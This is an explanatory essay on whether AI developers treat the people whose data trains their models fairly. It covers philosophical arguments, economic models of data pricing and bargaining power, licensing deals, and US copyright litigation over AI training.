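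Readers may lose as well. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Lisa Macpherson of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and Anna Tumadóttir of the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons say that creators used to supply content in return for acknowledgement and traffic from platforms, but that this bargain has broken down. Creators and publishers have responded with blocks, licences and lawsuits, and there is already measurably less open information online.

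All of these losses come from what developers do with the copies or how others react, not from the copying itself. So people whose income or community has shrunk have a much stronger claim than someone who posted a holiday photo ten years ago and has lost nothing since.

### Missing consent

But a person can have a complaint without losing anything. If a neighbour borrows your car without asking and returns it undamaged, you may reasonably object. The consent argument extends this reasoning to publishing. Permission covers only the uses a person could reasonably expect, and people who published before generative AI expected readers and search engines. They therefore never permitted training, and developers should have asked.

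Many artists and writers think it is unfair to train AI on their work without paying them. According to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026), artists who share work online often rely on copyright and expect nobody to use their work without permission, but have few ways to keep it out of training datasets. The queer and disabled fiction writers studied in *Precarity and Solidarity* (2024) all agreed that developers should not train on copyrighted creative work without consent and compensation. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), every creative worker in the sample wanted compensation, either through employment or as an extra payment. They agreed less about credit, which some thought should go to the employer that owned the work. These findings show that some creators feel strongly about payment, but they don't establish that creators have a right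 to it.

Anyone who publishes gives up some control. A critic can attack a novel, and a student can learn from it, without asking the novelist. If people could veto any use they hadn't foreseen, each new use of published work would need permission from everyone who had failed to predict it. The consent argument therefore also depends on the premise that people have a right to control whether their work is used to train AI. Some have already given up much of that control, as programmers do when they post under Stack Overflow's open licence.

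One reply is to judge fairness by the terms on which people shared their work, rather than by what they expected would happen to it. A search engine shows a short extract and a link, so the author gets some credit and perhaps a visitor. A chatbot can use the same page to answer a question without crediting the author or sending anyone to the page. On this narrower argument, developers act wrongly when they use the content without providing the credit and traffic that made sharing it worthwhile. A developer that provided both would have a better defence, even if nobody had foreseen its product.

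Another reply is that technology companies have applied a double standard to copyright. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, says that technology platforms spent decades enforcing powerful corporations' copyright at the expense of independent creators, such as music remixers and fan fiction writers, and that AI developers then scraped independent artists' work without regard for their consent. The complaint is fair, but relaxing the rules for remixers could also remove the double standard.

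### Relational injustice

Even with everyone's consent, training could be unfair to people who supplied no data. The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues this with an imaginary company, TattooView AI, whose system identifies suspected gang members from their tattoos. Suppose the company has a photograph of Adam's tattoo, taken while he was in prison, and the authorities use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Giving Adam a right to refuse would probably have protected them both.

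*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) then changes the story. Adam, a former gang member who regrets having joined, posts the photographs on a site for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the site. Adam has now chosen to share the data and approves of how the company uses it, but the authorities still detain Ben. Paying Adam would not help Ben, and neither would giving Adam stronger rights, because anyone else with the tattoo could supply a photograph.

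Viljoen calls Adam's relationship with the company "vertical" and the relationship between people who share some feature "horizontal". Ben's interest in the data depends on what it implies about him, whoever it came from. Economists call this effect of one person's data on others a data externality, but Viljoen thinks the term misses that data companies want the effect. A factory owner would gladly eliminate the factory's pollution, but the ability to draw conclusions about Ben from Adam's data is much of what makes that data valuable to a company.

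Viljoen therefore argues that neither payment nor consent can determine whether data production is fair. It is unjust when it creates exploitative or oppressive relations between people, and those it affects need a collective say over it. A second example compares two organisations that record every household's water use in a town prone to drought. Watercorp, a private company, might use the records to raise prices at busy times or sell insights to insurers. Waterorg, the public water authority, uses them to share out water fairly as it becomes scarce. If only consent and payment mattered, the two would be equally acceptable or equally wrong. Viljoen distinguishes them because residents have democratic representation in deciding Waterorg's goals and there are constitutional limits on how it may use the data, while neither is true of Watercorp.

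Some residents also object that Waterorg collects intimate details of their lives against their will, for policies likely to limit their water use. Viljoen replies that a single household gains little by opting out, since the authority can infer its habits from similar households. If many opt out, the plans become less accurate and the poorest, driest districts suffer most. Mandatory collection can therefore be legitimate if the institution fully recognizes everyone's interests.

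That reply shows why opting out is a poor way to influence water policy, but it is a weaker answer to a resident who simply doesn't want the authorities to know when they shower. A majority could also vote for surveillance that mainly burdens a minority. Viljoen recognises this danger and says that democratic governance should show special concern for minority interests, as well as decide which public should govern which data. Deciding which public should govern is very hard in the case of AI. A water authority serves one town, whereas a language model is trained on writing by people all over the world, and no legislature represents them all.

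Viljoen is also writing about data that describes people, but a physics textbook in a model's training data does not identify anyone as a suspect. The argument carries over best to AI's effects on work. If half of a country's illustrators licensed their pictures to a developer on good terms, the resulting image generator would compete with the other half too, even though they had refused.

### Common inheritance

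Under the relational argument, people have a claim because data affects them. US senator Bernie Sanders argues that everyone has one. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he reasons that the public should share in wealth that comes from a public resource, and that AI comes from one, "the accumulated knowledge, creativity and labor of mankind". He quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describing what models learn from in similar terms. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders later included ordinary people's tweets in this resource.

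Chan and colleagues put the idea in more economic terms. They define the digital commons as humanity's intellectual and cultural contributions in digital form, and say justice requires redistribution because a few companies capture the benefits. Developers charge for access to their models but don't bear the cost of producing the commons, so part of their revenue is rent, which here means income from controlling something valuable that others paid to create.

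The obvious objection is that the same argument would give the public a claim to almost everything people make. The Washington Examiner column *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* says, "Everything we create springs from the continuum of human knowledge", and includes Sanders's own houses as examples. Novelists learn from earlier novels and chemists from earlier chemistry, but hardly anyone thinks the public owns half of every novel and every drug.

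One could answer that AI developers copy the commons in bulk and could not make their product without it, while a novelist's debt to it is more diffuse. That difference is real, but it is one of degree. Or one could accept that novelists and chemists also owe society something, which they pay in tax. But then the argument supports taxing anyone who profits from inherited knowledge, and AI developers differ only in how much they may profit.

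Sanders compares AI with Norway's oil, which pays for a fund that benefits the whole country. But training a model on knowledge doesn't use it up the way burning oil does, so the public can't claim compensation for its loss. The article also says that developers have "essentially stolen" the work of writers, artists and others. This conflicts with the idea of a public resource, and a fund that pays Americans fits neither argument. Developers who stole from particular writers should repay those writers, but if the knowledge belongs to humanity, everyone has an equal claim, including people who have never published anything and people outside the United States, whose writing also trained the models.

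People who agree that AI companies owe the public can still disagree about how the companies should pay. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan agrees that AI is made from everyone's intellectual work, but opposes a public fund because it would give citizens a financial interest in the companies' success. He would rather tax the companies.

### The case for unpaid training

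People who defend current practice can accept that AI depends on human work and still argue that this kind of dependence creates no debt. Anyone may read a public web page, learn from it and earn money with what they learned, because facts, methods and styles are not the author's property, and on this view a model also learns general patterns. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, although critical of developers, reports their argument that training is fair use because the finished model does not reproduce its sources word for word. Fair use is the US rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission or payment.

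Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, rejects the idea that learning is stealing but shares the critics' worry that AI concentrates capability in a few companies. *The Knowledge Concentration* (Downes, 2026) argues that restricting access to books and online text is the wrong response and that people should develop alternative AI systems: "Let's not turn off the tap after only the rich have had their fill". This is a serious problem for proposals to make training data expensive, because the largest developers already have their copies and can afford licences. A new restriction might mainly stop a university or a small company from competing with them.

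But open data alone may not be enough for them to compete. Downes accepts that computing power is the current bottleneck but expects this to change. Chan and colleagues think the enormous cost of computing is one reason a few companies dominate. As long as that cost stays high, those companies will gain the most from data that is free to all.

The comparison with reading has other limits. Books3, a dataset that authors have accused Anthropic of training on, contained pirated books, whereas a person who reads in a library hasn't pirated anything. But that objection is to how a developer obtained the books, and wouldn't apply to one that bought them. Scale is a harder problem. A student who copies an illustrator's style takes years to learn it and becomes one more competitor, while an image generator can serve millions of customers at once. Defenders can answer that the benefits grow with scale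 too. The comparison does show that learning from public material isn't theft, but it doesn't show that the company that owns the model should keep all the proceeds, any more than a haulage firm's right to use public roads exempts it from tax.

Another defence is that people already receive a return in the form of free or cheap services. Hesmondhalgh's point that rewards need not be wages supports this. In March 2023, DALL-E 2 users received 15 free generations a month and could buy 115 more for $15, according to Chan and colleagues. An illustrator who had lost commissions got the same free allowance as someone who had never drawn anything. That is not unfair in itself, since public libraries also lend to people who have donated no books. But a town can vote to change how its library is run, whereas a developer controls the terms of even a generous return and can reduce a free allowance when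 it likes.

Defenders can also argue that most of the value comes from engineering and capital. Web pages are of little use to a chatbot's customers until someone has paid for chips, electricity and researchers. If the model fails, investors lose their money and the people who wrote the pages lose nothing. Much of the web was also open to every company, so access to it can't explain why only a few built leading models.

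This last point explains the differences between companies well, but not how much of the total value comes from data. Viljoen cites a rule of thumb in machine learning that the quality and quantity of training data affect performance more than anything else. But "most of the value" has no obvious meaning when data and engineering are both indispensable. Suppose a model earns $100 million but would earn nothing if it lacked either its training data or its engineering. If we measure each one's contribution by what would be lost without it, each is responsible for the full $100 million, and together they account for $200 million, twice what the model earned.

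By contrast, the marginal value of a single author's writing is usually close to zero, meaning that adding or removing it barely changes performance or revenue. The defence therefore works well against an individual who demands a large payment, but much less well against all data producers together.

### What each view would count as fair

Each argument implies its own test of whether a data relationship is fair. The table states these tests so that readers can apply them to a particular developer.

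| View | The relationship is fair if | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Companies pay properly for work that people do out of need, or whose use threatens their living | An annotator accepts very low pay because there is no other work |
| Dispossession | Companies do not treat other people's lives and culture as theirs to take, and leave them no worse off | A forum closes after its readers move to chatbots trained on its answers |
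| Consent | Developers keep to the terms on which people shared their data, and people can refuse new uses | A developer trains on pictures from 2012 and gives the illustrators neither a choice nor credit |
| Relational | Everyone the data affects has a say, and its use does not oppress anyone | The authorities detain Ben because of Adam's photograph |
| Common inheritance | The public shares in the wealth | A developer pays authors well and its owners keep the rest |
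| Defence of current practice | Developers obtain material legitimately, do not reproduce it, and leave others free to learn from it | A developer trains on pirated books |

A developer could pass some of these tests while failing others. Suppose it trains an image generator only on the work of illustrators who signed a clear contract for a good fee. It passes the consent test, and those illustrators can't easily complain of exploitation. But illustrators who refused may lose work to the generator without having any say, so the developer could fail the relational test. It would also fail the inheritance test if the public received nothing.

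Suppose that a national library trains a free model on everything its citizens have published online, after a public debate and a vote in parliament. The library pays nobody, but it could pass the relational and inheritance tests, since citizens had a say and all of them can use the result. If the library refused a poet's request to leave out their poems, the poet would still have a complaint under the consent test.

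## Why can one person not bargain over their data?

A poet who wants an AI developer to pay for their poems can do little except threaten to withhold them. The value of that threat depends on the most the developer would pay, which is what it would lose without the poems, and the least the poet would accept, which is what the poet would lose by letting the developer have them. Any price between those amounts leaves both sides better off, and bargaining determines the price.

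The most a developer would pay for one person's data is usually close to zero. When other people share similar data, the least a person would accept can also fall close to zero. Developers can also copy a great deal of data without asking, and when a company does make an offer, it usually writes the terms.

### One contributor in a million

Language models make mistakes when they predict text. Some are unavoidable, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. More training data reduces the rest in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law. If n is the amount of data, the avoidable error is proportional to n^(-a), where a is a small positive number. The smaller a is, the less each addition of data helps.

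Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 0.1 and that 1,000,000 people each contribute the same amount of equally useful data. If one person leaves, the avoidable error rises by about 0.00001 percent. The developer could not detect that rise, because training the same model twice from different random starting points changes the error by more. If half the people leave, the avoidable error is multiplied by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7.2 percent.

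Half a million effects of 0.00001 percent add up to only 5 percent, though. Their combined effect is larger because each departure makes the remaining data more important. Once half the people have left, one more departure does slightly more than twice as much damage as the first did. So a developer that paid each person only what it would lose without that person would pay them less than they are worth to it as a group. Shapley values, which average a person's effect over every order in which people could have joined, are one attempt to share out the difference.

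An exponent of 0.1 may be too low. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.5 for language models. The table shows the calculation repeated with those values.

| Who leaves, out of 1,000,000 | Rise in avoidable error, a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.00001% | 0.00003% | 0.00005% |
| 10,000 people | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
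| Half | 7.2% | 23% | 41% |
| Nine in ten | 26% | 100% | 216% |

A higher exponent makes a mass departure much more damaging, but it gives one person almost no extra leverage. Chan and colleagues concluded that an individual who threatens to withhold data has effectively no bargaining power, because a few data points are unlikely to change a model's performance noticeably.

Making a deal can also cost more than one person's data is worth. If someone's posts are worth 40 cents to a developer, it will cost more than that to find the author, check that they own the work, agree terms and send the money. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, deals with individual creators are smaller than the minimum AI developers will consider.

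Software might reduce these costs. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, propose AI agents that would negotiate licences for creators. But they accept that one work in a massive training set often has a marginal value close to zero, and they do not expect their agents to win meaningful payment for every work. Even if negotiating cost nothing, a creator whose contribution is worth 40 cents could get at most 40 cents.

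The calculation's main weakness is that it treats contributors as interchangeable. The error is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a serious loss. If the only 500 people who write online in a small language withdrew their work, the average would barely move, but the model might become useless in that language. The calculation also assumes that the developer cannot replace the data it loses. In practice, the developer may find another contributor or generate synthetic data, which further weakens one person's threat to withdraw. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas warn that evidence becomes sparse beyond about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of public web text. The same curve may not continue indefinitely, and it may not hold for specialised data.

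### Data that gives away other people's secrets

Low marginal value explains why developers offer so little, but not why people accept so little for data they consider private. Part of the explanation is that data externalities, which put Ben in detention because of Adam's photograph in Viljoen's example, also affect prices.

Suppose Maria and Tom do similar jobs for the same employer, and a platform wants to know their salaries. Each values keeping their salary private at $10. Because their pay is similar, learning one salary reveals most of the other, which takes away $8 of the other person's privacy. The platform first buys Maria's salary for $10. Tom now has only $2 of privacy left to protect, so he accepts $2 for his. The platform has paid $12 for $20 of privacy. Tom is $8 worse off, but he would have lost the same amount by refusing, because Maria's sale had already revealed most of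 his salary.

The platform may do even better by approaching them at the same time. If each expects the other to sell, each has only $2 left to protect, and the platform can learn both salaries for $4. But if each were sure the other would refuse, neither would accept less than $10.

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) sets out a general version of this problem. Each user i has a characteristic X_i, such as an income or a taste, that a platform wants to estimate. The characteristics are jointly normal and can be correlated, so knowing one person's can help predict another's. A user's data is S_i = X_i + Z_i, where Z_i is random noise. "Leaked information" about a user is the amount by which all the shared data reduces the platform's average squared error in estimating X_i. Each unit of it is worth 1 to the platform and is a loss of v_i to the user, where v_i is how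 much the user values privacy. The platform offers each user a price, and the users decide whether to sell.

When more people share, the platform learns more about everyone, but each person's own data adds less to what it already knows. The platform only has to pay for that addition. In equilibrium, the price for user i is

price = v_i × (leaked information if i shares − leaked information if i does not share),

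with everyone else's decisions held fixed. The more other people have already given away about user i, the lower this price is, and the platform pays user i nothing for what they gave away.

In the model's two-user case, assume that complete knowledge of either person's characteristic would cost that person $100, and that the correlation between the two characteristics is 0.9. If only one person sells, their noisy data reveals half of what there is to know, and the price is $50. If both sell, the price falls to about $22 each, so the platform pays $44 in total, less than it would have paid for one person's data. Each person loses about $63 of privacy. Buying from both becomes cheaper than buying from one once the correlation passes about 0.85. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform would still profit if the users valued their privacy at 2.8 times what the information was worth to it.

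Many people say they value privacy but give their data away for very little. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people may care a great deal about privacy but have little left to protect. A low price is therefore poor evidence of what privacy is worth to people, though some economists have taken it to show that they do not really care. Still, some people who click "I agree" don't mind sharing their data, and others haven't read the terms.

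The harm is greatest when people who don't mind sharing their data reveal facts about people who do mind. In one of the model's examples, members of one community of ten value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their information, while members of a second community of ten value theirs more than the platform does. Even a weak correlation between the two communities' data can make the data market so harmful that closing it would leave people and the platform better off overall.

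Adding a second platform does not reliably help. Users may split between the two, which can raise the price of their data because each platform has data on fewer similar people, but a divided network is also less useful to its members. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could transform the data before a sale so that it reveals nothing about anyone who refused to sell. The intermediary would need the refusers' data as well, and the scheme works only if everyone trusts it.

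Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, model an intermediary that pays consumers for information about how much they would spend on a product, then sells it to a company that uses it to set prices. If the data is anonymous, the company learns about the market as a whole, and each additional consumer's data adds less to what it knows. As the number of consumers grows, the payment to each person falls towards zero and the total paid stays below a fixed limit, but the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of consumers.

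Paying Maria $10 and then Tom $2 resembles a strategy in this model called "divide and conquer". The intermediary approaches people in turn and pays each one only for what their data adds to the data of those before them. This costs more than making all the offers at once, but it guarantees that everyone accepts. Even so, if the market grows from a million people to a billion, the model's upper limit on total payments rises by only about 47 percent, while the intermediary's revenue grows roughly a thousandfold.

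The result changes if the intermediary sells data that identifies people. Payments then stay above zero however large the market becomes, because only Tom's data can reveal what is unique to Tom. Externalities can also be good. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of people with different health needs who share the same mistaken view of a treatment's risks. Pooling their health data can help each of them correct the mistake. In that case, an intermediary may be unable to make a profit even though sharing would benefit everyone, and the market would produce too little data rather than too much.

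Both models are about data that describes people. They fit private conversations with chatbots quite well, but they fit a forum answer about sorting a list less well, because it reveals almost nothing about anyone. Similar reasoning could still apply to people's work. If thousands of illustrators with similar styles have already licensed their pictures to a developer, another illustrator protects very little income by refusing, so even a small fee looks worth taking. This assumes that the developer needs a licence and that the other illustrators are close substitutes.

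The models also assume that people know how much others have revealed about them, which is unrealistic. Tom might hold out for the full $10 because he doesn't know that Maria has sold her data. But he would probably get nothing, since the platform already knows most of what it wanted.

### Selling something the buyer can copy

Suppose a retired lift engineer offers to sell an AI developer a notebook describing unusual faults for $5,000. The developer cannot tell whether the notes are worth that much without reading them. Once it has read them, it has the information and no longer needs to buy it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now known as Arrow's information paradox, in 1962.

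Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that the paradox is especially severe for data, because someone who inspects a dataset can keep a perfect copy of it, not just a memory. If the engineer refuses to show the notes, the developer cannot tell them from bad ones. So it will offer a price for average notes, and people with excellent notes will not sell.

Large sellers can convince a buyer that their data is valuable without giving it away. They can provide a sample, rely on their reputation, or sue a buyer who breaks a confidentiality agreement. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes that buyers test samples of a dataset on small models and use the results to estimate how much the whole dataset would help a large one. A newspaper with a million articles can spare a thousand for such a test, but an engineer with 40 pages of notes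 would have to give away much of what they are selling.

The developer also has to know whether the seller has the right to sell the data, which it can't discover by reading it. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, over 70 percent of which omitted licence information. A lawyer can check the rights to one big archive with roughly the same effort as the rights to one notebook.

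Data remains cheap to copy after it is sold, and *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains why this pushes its price down. In a competitive market, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of producing one more unit, and one more copy of a file costs almost nothing. For example, if ten websites hold the same recipe, a developer needs to get it from only one of them.

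People who produce information have traditionally escaped this problem through intellectual property, secrecy, market power or public funding. Someone who posts a recipe on a forum has given up secrecy and has no market power. Copyright may protect the wording, but not the ingredients or the method. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to worsen the problem by making it easier to extract the parts of a work that the law doesn't protect, which would give people a reason to publish less.

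Their argument applies to competitive markets, and not all information has competition. A newspaper can charge for access to an exclusive story on the morning it is published, even though copies are free to make, because nobody else has the same story to sell. But most people's posts have many close substitutes.

A low price for data is not always bad for society. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2020) find that sharing data widely can bring large social gains, even after allowing for privacy, because data is nonrival, meaning that many companies can use the same data at once. For example, ten companies with the same collection of medical scans can compete to build the best tool for detecting tumours, whereas if one company controls the scans, only that company can use them to build one. But companies may hoard data because they fear that a rival will use it to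 replace them.

They propose giving consumers the property rights to their data. Consumers would weigh their privacy against the money they could make by selling the data to many companies, and in the model this comes close to the best possible outcome. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Tonetti called it a "win-win situation".

A platform can get data from people too cheaply and then refuse to let any other company use it. The problems described in *Too Much Data* and in Jones and Tonetti's work can therefore occur together, even though the two papers seem to contradict each other. *Too Much Data* cites an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's work among those that expect markets to share too little data.

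In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, users already own their data and are free to refuse to sell it, yet they can still end up selling it for a fraction of what their privacy is worth to them. Jones and Tonetti make a good case that consumers who owned their data would share it more widely than companies do, but this doesn't show that one consumer could hold out for a better price.

*Is Data Nonrivalrous*, a commentary from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, points out that the case for wide sharing also depends on what "nonrival" means. Copying a dataset can still reduce what its owner can charge. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that buyers pay extra for exclusive access and that the value of data falls as access spreads. Some data also becomes less useful, such as an exam for AI models, which stops measuring their ability once its questions have leaked into their training data.

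### Few buyers and fixed terms

The price of valuable data depends on who makes the offer. Suppose the platform would pay up to $30 to learn Maria's salary, and she would accept as little as $10. If they haggled as equals, they might settle on about $20. If the platform can instead make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can offer $10 and keep the whole $20 gain. Acemoglu and colleagues assume offers of this kind, so users in their model never receive more than the least they would accept.

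Maria could resist a low offer if another buyer wanted the same information. In Jia and colleagues' collection of 73 public data deals, OpenAI was the buyer in 24, Google in six and Perplexity, an AI search company, in three. That market is concentrated but not a monopoly, though the collection leaves out private deals. The market has also grown. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of content licensing deals at around 280 by April 2026.

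Having more buyers would help someone who wrote a few forum posts much less than it would help a newspaper, which could use competing offers to negotiate a higher price. Because data is nonrival, the writer could in principle sell the same posts to ten developers, but each would pay almost nothing, so the total would still be very small.

Most people never deal with these buyers. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts, and the people who wrote them are not party to the agreement. Jia and colleagues found that only six of their 73 deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who produced the data. Only one of those six disclosed an amount, about $2,500, while the disclosed value of the other deals came to $677.3 million. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that seven of 24 major deals paid the original creators. Some creators may receive money that nobody has reported,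 since 57 of the 73 deals disclosed no amount, but neither count suggests that paying creators is normal.

The agreement people do see is the platform's terms of service. Vincent and colleagues describe billions of "seemingly low-stakes" exchanges in which individuals supply data and get a service. The data in any one exchange is worth so little that it is sensible not to spend an hour reading the terms. People also agree before they know what they will reveal, as Bergemann and colleagues assume in their model. Someone who signs up to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets can't know that in a year they will be asking it about an illness.

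A company that crawls the web does not make people an offer for their data. Its crawler copies a page unless the site blocks it or the law prevents it, so a person who does nothing supplies their data for free. The economic models assume that a company must persuade people to sell, so they are too optimistic for people whose work is on the open web.

On platforms, people have even less bargaining power because they lose something by leaving. Imagine a photographer who gets $50 a month of business through a photo-sharing site and would pay $5 a month to keep their pictures out of AI training. If the site changes its terms to allow training, the photographer will complain but stay. The company could make the change almost ten times as bad for the photographer before they would leave.

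Much of that $50 comes from other people using the site. Photographers and clients each go where they can find the other. If everyone moved to a new site on the same day, they would lose very little, but whoever moves first loses nearly all their business. Acemoglu and colleagues include this network effect when they add competition to their model. They assume that a platform becomes more valuable as others join, and that it is worth more to each user than the greatest privacy loss it could cause. As a result, everybody in the model joins a platform.

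Users are not locked in to every site. Programmers, for instance, largely stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow once they had somewhere else to ask. Lock-in also explains little about why an illustrator with a personal website cannot bargain. The illustrator depends on no platform, but a crawler can still copy the pictures.

### Who can bargain alone

Some sellers avoid most of these problems. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, got a deal with OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. One of its old articles probably matters no more to a model than one good forum post. But News Corp can withhold all its articles at once, so a developer that refuses its terms risks a loss closer to the bottom rows of the table than the top one. News Corp also publishes new articles every day, which developers can't have copied in advance.

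The company's journalists do not share that power. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the deal among those that pay the original creators nothing. Reddit is in a similar position, except that it never paid for the writing. A large archive therefore gives its owner bargaining power, but whether the writers benefit depends on their agreement with the owner.

Prices for single items vary widely. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas record that HarperCollins licensed books to Microsoft for $5,000 a title, split equally between publisher and author, while the image library Freepik sold pictures for two to four cents each. At Freepik's prices, a photographer would earn $20 to $40 for 1,000 pictures, before any commission. Books are longer and harder to replace than stock photographs, which probably explains some of the difference. The publisher's size or the buyer's fear of a lawsuit may explain the rest.

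Experts can also bargain well, especially over data that does not exist yet. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce training data for AI developers, had annualised revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and pays the specialists by the hour. A cardiologist who writes new diagnostic problems for a model largely avoids Arrow's paradox, because the developer can judge the cardiologist's qualifications without seeing the answers. A crawler cannot copy problems that have not been written, and the work may give the model a skill it lacks. Jurcys and Fenwick expect individual negotiation to work better for specialised, recent or authenticated material like this than for general web text.

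The cardiologist's position is still weaker than News Corp's. If 500 other cardiologists could write the same problems, the developer can hire one of them instead. Once it has bought enough problems, another problem adds little. An hourly fee also pays for the work only once, however many models the developer trains with it.

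## What rights and payments do people have today?

People who can't bargain over their data may still have legal rights in it. As of December 2026, those rights depended on whether a person owned a copyright, had posted something on a platform or was described in someone else's data. Copyright owners could sue AI developers, and some were due a payment. Platform users had usually agreed to let the platform use what they posted and sell access to it. People described in data had rights in Europe but few in the United States. One person can belong to all three groups, such as a novelist who uses a chatbot and has been in the newspapers.

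### Fair use and the authors' lawsuits

Copyright lets its owner control who may copy a work, such as a book or picture. Developers copy works to train AI on them, so they need either permission or a legal exception. In the United States they rely on fair use, which requires a judge to weigh four factors without a set formula: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work.

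Two federal judges in San Francisco applied fair use law to language models within two days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued over the training of Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use because it was highly transformative. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. Alsup also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and he ruled that fair use did not excuse this.

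In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued over Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he thought training without permission would often be illegal. A model that can write large numbers of romance novels may reduce sales of human-written novels, even if it copies no sentences from those novels. Chhabria called this harm "market dilution" and expected it to decide many cases. The authors lost because they offered almost no evidence of it.

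The plaintiffs had also argued that Llama could reproduce their text, but in tests it produced no more than 50 words from any of their books. Finally, they claimed that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this claim as circular, because anyone who makes fair use of a work avoids a fee the owner would have liked to charge, and no use would be fair if that counted as harm.

The two judges disagreed about competition from AI-generated works. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to competing books. Chhabria answered that teaching children doesn't let one person produce countless competing works in very little time. Chhabria has the better economic argument because of this difference in scale, which also weakens the comparison between training and reading. It is harder to say whether copyright should protect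 authors from competing works that copy none of their sentences, because it usually hasn't.

Neither ruling binds other judges. *Kadrey* was not a class action, so even Meta's victory applied only to those 13 authors.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated copies. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each registered work, with the highest amounts for deliberate infringement. For 482,000 books, the total would be about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and called it "meaningful relief", according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

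The payment is about $3,000 per book. To qualify, a book had to be among those Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries and have an ISBN or Amazon's own identifier. Its owner also must have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. A little over 482,000 books qualified, about 7 percent of the seven million copies, although many of the copies were duplicates. Authors who had never registered their books, including many outside the United States, got nothing.

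Owners had claimed about 91 percent of the eligible books by the time the court approved the settlement. The class includes any "legal or beneficial copyright owner", according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, so an owner need not be the author. A beneficial owner is typically an author who has transferred the copyright to a publisher in return for royalties. If the author and publisher split the payment equally, the author gets about $1,500, less than the $2,500 that HarperCollins authors could get by licensing a book to Microsoft.

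Martínez-Olguín rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' fees too high (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026). The fees came to $101 million, and two law firms that were excluded from the award have appealed (Law360, *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*).

The money has been slow to arrive. The settlement's administrator expected to send the first payments, covering only about 70 percent of each award, in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest would follow after Anthropic's last payment into the fund. If an author and publisher disagree about how to divide an award, the payment waits for a later round, and a court-appointed official can settle the dispute. In October the writer Shelley Powers complained in *Anthropic Settlement* (2026) that the administrator still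 listed seven of Powers's works as disputed, even though author and publisher had both confirmed the same split.

The settlement compensates owners for piracy but does not license their books for future training. A developer that buys one copy of each book and scans it could still rely on Alsup's ruling. At $20 a copy, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million. So the settlement gives developers a strong reason to avoid pirate sites but much less reason to pay authors for training.

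### The Third Circuit's ruling on Ross

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against the AI developer ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court opinions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that would answer a legal question with passages from opinions. The opinions were free to use, but ROSS also needed examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. It hired a contractor, which wrote about 25,000 memos and turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions.

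The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, ruled in February 2025 that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The appeal court agreed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the opinion, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and found that the headnotes were creative enough to deserve copyright. ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, hoping to compete with it directly. It advertised itself against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

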